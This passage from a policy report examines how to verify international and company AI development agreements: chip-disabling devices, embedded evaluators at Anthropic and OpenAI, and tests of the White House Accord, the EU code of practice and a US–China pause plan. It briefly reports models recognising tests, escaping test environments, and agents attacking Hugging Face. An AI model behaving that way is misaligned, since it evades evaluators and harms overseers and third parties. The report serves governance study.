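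Such a device could shrink a cheat's lead as well as raise its chance of being caught. A state that expels ordinary inspectors keeps all its chips and can start racing the same day. With sealed devices, it would have to break the seals first and would lose any chips the devices destroyed. In Gan's model, a follower that lost three-quarters of its chips would do its own research at half the pace. In the earlier catch-up example, this would extend the leader's response window from 12 months to about 16, if the follower still learned from the leader at the same rate. The members would then need about 27 percent less monitoring to deter a breakout.

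A state may also fear that whoever designed the device can switch off its chips during a crisis. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. They also want open designs and ways to check that a finished chip matches its design, since a state can't rely on a supplier it doesn't trust. Until engineers solve those problems, a device strong enough to restrain cheating may also frighten states that comply.

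### Evaluators inside the company

The most informative trials of 2026 put evaluators inside companies. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Embedded evaluators can observe training as well as the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also do harm inside the company long before release, or behave differently because it recognises a test. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument applies directly to speed limits and pauses, because a protocol that restricts development can't rely on checks that start after development ends.

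METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has carried out the kind of check a speed limit would need. From August to October 2026, it examined how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an eleven-week visit in which the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on computing, staffing and model performance. METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

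Suppose a protocol had limited Anthropic to 1.5 times its earlier pace. The central estimate would have indicated a breach, but the limit lies at the edge of the interval. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, which would have cleared the company. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. More access might narrow the range, but there is also no agreed measure of AI progress. A limit on something inspectors can count, such as chips or training compute, would be easier to verify but would limit danger less directly.

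The visit also shows how a company can protect its secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and could disclose whether its findings relied on redacted evidence. Coe and Vaynman suggest a similar arrangement, in which a third party sees everything and reports only whether the rules are being kept. They warn that it works only if both sides trust the third party to report breaches and keep secrets. A competitor deciding whether to keep to a shared speed limit would have to trust METR's judgment of much of the evidence without seeing it.

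Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace, but Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality within its own staff. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

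OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16: Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo has a team of six at the company for four months, and METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

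Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. The assessors receive only some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, and only for selected projects. The rule on employee conversations matters most for compliance, because it gives the company some control over evidence from its own staff. The right to report a refusal partly remedies this, since repeated refusals would themselves be a warning.

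These trials test safety practices and measure progress, but none yet enforces a limit that a company would profit from breaking. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Evaluators also need to work quickly. METR's visit took eleven weeks, about as long as a company three months behind an equally equipped leader would need to catch up. A periodic assessment of that length could confirm a breach just as the time to respond ran out. In a close race, evaluators would have to monitor companies continuously and raise an alarm before finishing a report.

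### Between companies and between states

| | Checks between companies | Checks between states |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Independent evaluators or a national regulator | Officials from the rival state or an international body |
| Who pays | Donors, the company or taxpayers | The member governments |
| Who can compel access | The government | Nobody |
| Secrets at stake | Training methods, unreleased models and business plans | The same, plus military uses and the location of vital data centres |
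| Harm from a leak | Lost sales or a lost lead | Lost military security as well |

Payment affects independence more when companies are involved. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, but it received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they assess. A company can still choose the evaluator and decide whether to invite it back, so a law that guaranteed access and funded the work through taxes or a levy would protect evaluators better than good intentions.

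Between states, trust is a bigger problem than money. Neither the United States nor China is likely to give the other's officials employee-like access to its leading laboratories. A neutral evaluator would face the same suspicion as the inspectors in Iraq, whose government had reason to think that some of them worked for its enemy. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a more realistic model. It provided for close monitoring of civilian reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases that might have held evidence of weapons work. Coe and Vaynman defend this gap because Iran might have rejected an agreement without it.

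AI secrets are also unusually easy to use. An inspector who learns a better training method has acquired part of the rival's lead, which isn't true of one who learns where a missile is. Inspections could therefore increase what Gan calls diffusion. If they raised it by a fifth in the catch-up example, the leader's response window would shrink from 12 months to about 11, and the states would need roughly 10 percent more monitoring to deter a breakout. That would be tolerable for a check that catches many breaches, but not worthwhile for one that reveals training methods and adds little to what chip counts and satellites already show.

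Checks on the number and location of chips, limits on the links between them, and narrow interviews are therefore better candidates for a first agreement between states than access to models or code. Governments can begin work on the harder checks before they agree on any limit. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Following the example of the Joint Verification Experiment, each government could bring its sensors to an ordinary data centre in the other country and measure a computing job whose details both already knew. Neither would have to expose a secret model, and the results would show how often the sensors gave false alarms. Governments would benefit from knowing this early, because frequent false alarms can keep an agreement from starting.

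## Three current arrangements put through the tests

This section tests three arrangements. Companies have signed two of them, an accord at the White House and a European code backed by a binding law. The third is a research group's detailed proposal for a treaty between the United States and China. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrations, not forecasts.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. The company signatories were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, xAI's Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large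 models, are not on the list, and neither is any Chinese or European developer.

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text, which describes four layers of controls and audits:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
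2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

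The accord passes the participation test, mainly because membership requires little. Several signatories already had internal safety teams and outside testers. A company that left would save the price of an audit but would annoy the president and might worry its customers. *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which three-quarters of Americans thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent major damage.

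The pact fails the compliance test. It states no penalty for a company that ignores it, and Trump called it only "morally binding". Connor Martin used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, where the law requires such agreements to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he points out that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. The word "will" appears only in the promise to meet. The text also describes each company as "committed" to the controls, which is slightly firmer, but it gives no deadline and no measure of success.

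Martin's larger objection is that the companies' incentives haven't changed. Moving staff and chips from capability to safety pays a company only if the safety work brings in at least as much money as the capability work it replaces. Anthropic lost $8 billion on its operations in 2025, on revenue of $4.6 billion, so it has little room for spending that doesn't pay. The board committee is a weak check at a company like Meta, where Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and can replace the directors.

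The accord also fails the sufficiency test. It sets no limit on capability or speed, so a company could satisfy all four layers while developing as fast as it can. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Better controls could still prevent some accidents like those Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed, in which models got out of test environments.

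Anthropic and OpenAI have since brought in embedded evaluators, which covers much of what the third layer describes. But ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that both had promised such access two weeks before the accord, so the accord probably didn't cause their decision. A similar step by a signatory that had not already promised one would be better evidence of the accord's influence.

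The most useful change would be to have the fourth layer's auditors report to somebody outside the company. At present a bad report goes to the audited company's own board. Competitors and governments don't see it, so competitors can't make their own restraint depend on the findings and governments can't attach penalties to them. Representative Ro Khanna wants the auditors to report to a federal agency. The agency could publish a simple verdict on each company without releasing the company's secrets, and Congress could add penalties later.

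Supporters answer that a stricter text would have had fewer signatures. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" that the whole industry could agree on, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), and Amodei also called it a start. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes this kind of self-regulation as in many ways a positive step, though one that leaves questions open. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, says existing law would punish a company that neglected security. The argument about signatures has some merit, since Meta and Anthropic rarely sign the same safety document. Sacks's argument holds for ordinary accidents, but not for a catastrophe so large that no company could pay for it afterwards.

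### Competition law

Even if all six companies wanted to add a speed limit on development, they might break the law by agreeing on one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a promise among competitors to produce less as one of the clearest violations, and a joint promise to develop models more slowly looks similar. A company can face criminal fines of $100 million or more, its managers can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

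A good motive is a weak defence for an agreement not to compete. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a society of engineers defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that cheap bids would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for public safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Companies that defended a joint pause by arguing that racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

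Agreements to hold back technology are equally suspect under European law. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although the three had not fixed any prices. An AI pause is different because it would delay a technology that might endanger the public rather than one that protected it, and European law allows agreements whose benefits to consumers outweigh the harm. But the companies would have to prove the benefit, and they would find out whether they had succeeded only after taking the legal risk.

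The expected legal penalty reduces the value of an agreement in the participation test, just as monitoring does. In Gan's two-actor example, mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race, and enough monitoring to deter cheating reduces that gain by 0.86, to 0.64. If the expected penalty were greater than 0.64, two companies that both wanted to slow down would do better to race. The law also forces companies to be vague about their plans. In a stag hunt, each company needs to know exactly what the other will do, but a private exchange of development schedules is the sort of evidence a prosecutor looks for.

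Much cooperation is still legal. Each company can slow down on its own, publish its safety research and announce its own rules. Competitors can usually set technical standards together if the standards don't unfairly exclude anyone. This is probably why the accord's promise to meet covers standards and best practices but not the pace of development. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in September that his company didn't need an exemption from competition law before it started work on safety. He was right about safety work, but the law may still prohibit rivals from agreeing to limit the pace of development.

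Amodei wants the government to waive the restrictions so that companies can coordinate. Martin thinks Trump's signature could plausibly signal that federal enforcers would not enforce them, though he calls its meaning unclear. A pause that relied on such a signal would be fragile, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can bring their own cases, and the next administration may not share Trump's view.

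The Defense Production Act offers a safer route. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies to meet a threat to national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against competition claims. The Attorney General must first find that no less restrictive agreement would do. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Another safer route is for Congress to impose a speed limit. Companies would then be obeying a law instead of making a deal, and competitors are free to lobby for a law together. A legal limit would also bind companies that never wanted an agreement.

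### The European code of practice

The European Union has a law of that kind, the AI Act, though it doesn't limit speed. The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter covers dangerous capabilities, and its other two chapters cover transparency and copyright.

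Companies could choose how much to sign. This was the position when the Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025:

| Extent of signature | Companies |
|---|---|
| Whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and about 20 smaller companies |
| Safety and security chapter only | xAI |
| None of it | Meta, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba |

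Under the safety chapter, a company has to assess at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and go ahead with a model only if the risk is below that level. It normally has to bring in independent evaluators, and it sends its safety framework and its report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. An evaluator's finding can therefore reach a regulator, which the White House Accord doesn't provide for.

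The law makes refusing to sign the code much less attractive. Suppose that following the safety chapter costs a company 10. If the code were purely voluntary, refusing would save all 10. But the AI Act also applies to companies that refuse, and they must show the Commission that their own methods are adequate. If those methods cost 9 and proving them adequate costs another 2, signing is cheaper by 1. The code therefore passes the participation test for most large Western developers, even without a reward for joining.

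Meta refused to sign the code anyway, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. In the example, a company whose own methods cost only 6 would gain by refusing, since it would pay 8 instead of 10. Fourteen months later, Meta signed the White House Accord, which had no law behind it. Meta's refusal in Europe does less damage than refusing a voluntary agreement would, because the AI Act's duties still apply to it.

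On compliance, the duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2, 2026. Companies have until August 2, 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can take the company's commitments under the code into account when it sets the fine. It can also demand documents, test models itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

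A company with annual revenue of €100 billion could face a fine of up to €3 billion. If skipping some of its duties would save it €300 million, a 10 percent chance of the full fine is enough to deter it. If skipping them would win it a lead worth €5 billion, even a certain fine would not deter it. Losing the European market might, but only if the Commission acted before the lead became decisive. The code therefore passes the compliance test for ordinary corner-cutting but probably fails it for a breakout.

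It passes the sufficiency test only in part. The law applies to models that a company puts on the European market. For those models, the safety chapter covers development as well as release, but a company could avoid the law by keeping its most dangerous model for internal research or selling it only outside Europe. A foreign developer that lets anyone download its model has the same duties as Google, but a fine is hard to collect if the developer has no European offices or revenue. The code also does not limit the total pace of development.

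The term most worth changing lets each company choose its own acceptable level of risk. A cautious company that sets a low level will stop sooner than a reckless competitor and lose customers to it, even though both are following the code. A common level would remove that disadvantage and prevent the most optimistic company from deciding the acceptable risk for everyone. Because a regulator would impose the common level, the companies would not need an agreement that might break competition law.

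The code's defenders would reply that nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well enough to set a threshold in advance. According to the code, methods for making these models safe are still developing. A bad common threshold could block harmless models while allowing dangerous ones, and companies would design their tests to pass it. Companies also have to justify their own levels to the AI Office, which can question a lax one. This is a good argument against a single threshold for every danger, but a weaker one against a shared minimum for one or two capabilities that companies already test for, such as practical help with biological weapons.

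### Plan A

Plan A is the most developed proposal for an agreement that would stop frontier development for years. The AI Futures Project published it in 2026 as part of a scenario called *AI 2040*. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Training takes place only in audited clusters, and the two countries make their research transparent.

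The participation test is relatively simple with only two members, because either state's departure would end the pause. If the payoffs are like those in Gan's example, each state does better inside the agreement at first, even after paying for inspections. The six years between signing and pausing would also help, because inspectors could practise on ordinary data centres and each government could learn how reliable the other was before giving up much. But the test depends on how governments see their interests, and the American president doesn't currently want such a deal. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported his refusal, which came days after the companies signed the accord and despite progress at a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping.

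The proposal is weakest on compliance. In Gan's example, monitoring deters cheating until month 18.9 of a pause, or until month 25.5 if the follower has to match the leader's safety research and month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. Plan A's pause lasts 60 months. The planned restart would deter cheating only near the end of the pause, because a breakout has to succeed before the leader resumes. By then compute would have grown so much that a follower could catch up in little more than a month, so the restart would deter cheating only from around month 59. A follower would therefore gain from cheating for more than three years, from month 18.9 until then.

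These dates don't apply exactly to Plan A, because its pause starts when AI matches top human experts, while Gan's starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering. In Gan's calibration, models at the higher level make research ten times as fast with the same compute, which would help a cheat. But development is so rapid near that level that a follower six months behind would have much further to go. Plan A's transparency rule would make secret work harder, but it could also let the follower catch up with the leader, and closer rivals have less time to respond to a breakout.

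The change that would help most is a limit on the growth of compute. Gan's equations, with the baseline cost of monitoring, imply that monitoring would deter cheating for the full five years if compute doubled about every 15 months from the start of the pause, instead of every six months. Each state's compute would then grow about 16-fold over those five years, compared with about 1,000-fold at the baseline rate. If the follower also had to match the leader's safety research, doubling once a year would be slow enough.

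Supporters of Plan A could object that this gives up too much. Chips can serve hospitals, schools and businesses during a pause, and the domestic proposals in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* are designed to let companies keep earning money this way. One option would reserve at least 70 percent of a company's compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, and the company would have to publish the code and results of that research. If it used the research share for capability work instead, it would be paying for work that all its competitors could use.

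Auditing is another, more direct answer. Gan's follower can use all its research compute in a secret breakout. Under Plan A, auditors would watch the declared clusters, so a cheat would have to rely on hidden chips or disguise its work. By the same equations, the full five-year pause could survive the baseline growth of compute if a secret programme never had more than about 2 percent of the compute that Gan's follower has. The pause could therefore hold without a limit on new chips, but only with almost complete auditing. If inspectors could account for only 90 percent of the compute, a secret programme could have the other 10 percent, about five times what the pause could survive. Slowing the growth of compute as well would let inspectors miss more.

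Plan A could pass the sufficiency test if it also dealt with outsiders. Its two member states would stop the most advanced work in the world, which would remove most of the danger at first. But five years is more than twice the time Scher and colleagues thought the next-closest actor would need to catch up, and by 2035 cheaper training might allow many more actors to continue the work. The two members would have to keep chips from outsiders, as in the MIRI agreement, and limit who could read the research they shared with each other.

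### Where talks would start

A negotiation on anything like Plan A would start from very little. The closest thing the two governments have to a joint safety procedure is the September 2026 hotline for AI incidents, which doesn't restrain either of them but could prevent misunderstandings. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had attacked a Chinese company instead, for instance, Beijing could have mistaken an accident for an American operation, and an early call could have prevented that. During a later pause, an accused state could use the hotline to explain a suspicious finding within hours, before the other state used up weeks of its response window on an investigation.

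Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they promised to notify each other of accidents that might lead to a nuclear explosion, and SALT I followed in 1972. The sequence is encouraging but doesn't show that the hotline led to the treaty, which also needed better satellites. A hotline also works only if both sides are willing to answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A duty to report certain incidents within a fixed time would be a better basis for trust than a hotline that either side may ignore, because each side could learn about the other's reliability from the reports it made or failed to make.

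Amodei has described several possible agreements between two countries that would go further than a hotline. The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both countries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves would be harder still. He argues that a state would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from extremely fast progress to merely fast progress. That may be true if both countries slow down together, but neither can yet check whether the other has done so.

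The AI Futures Project suggests another way to begin, even though its own scenario puts the treaty before serious domestic regulation. The United States could first limit its own companies, which would leave Chinese developers with less capable models to copy and fewer secrets to steal. It could then tighten the limit if China adopted a similar one and relax it if China sped up. In the project's example, this regime reduces the risk of AI takeover from 75 percent to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead. A 40 percent risk would fail almost any sufficiency test, but the rule would give China a reason to respond, and China's response would be some evidence of whether a treaty was possible.

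| Arrangement | Participation | Compliance | Sufficiency | Most useful change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Passes, because joining costs little | Fails, with no penalty and no outside reporting | Fails, with no limit on capability or speed | Auditors report to a federal agency |
| European code, safety chapter | Passes for most large Western developers, because the law binds those who refuse too | Passes for ordinary corner-cutting, probably fails for a breakout | Passes in part, within the European market | A common level of acceptable risk |
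| Plan A | Could pass, but Trump rejects cooperation with China | Passes for about 19 of 60 months on Gan's baseline, longer with slower compute growth or near-complete auditing | Could pass if members also restrain outsiders | A limit on the growth of compute |
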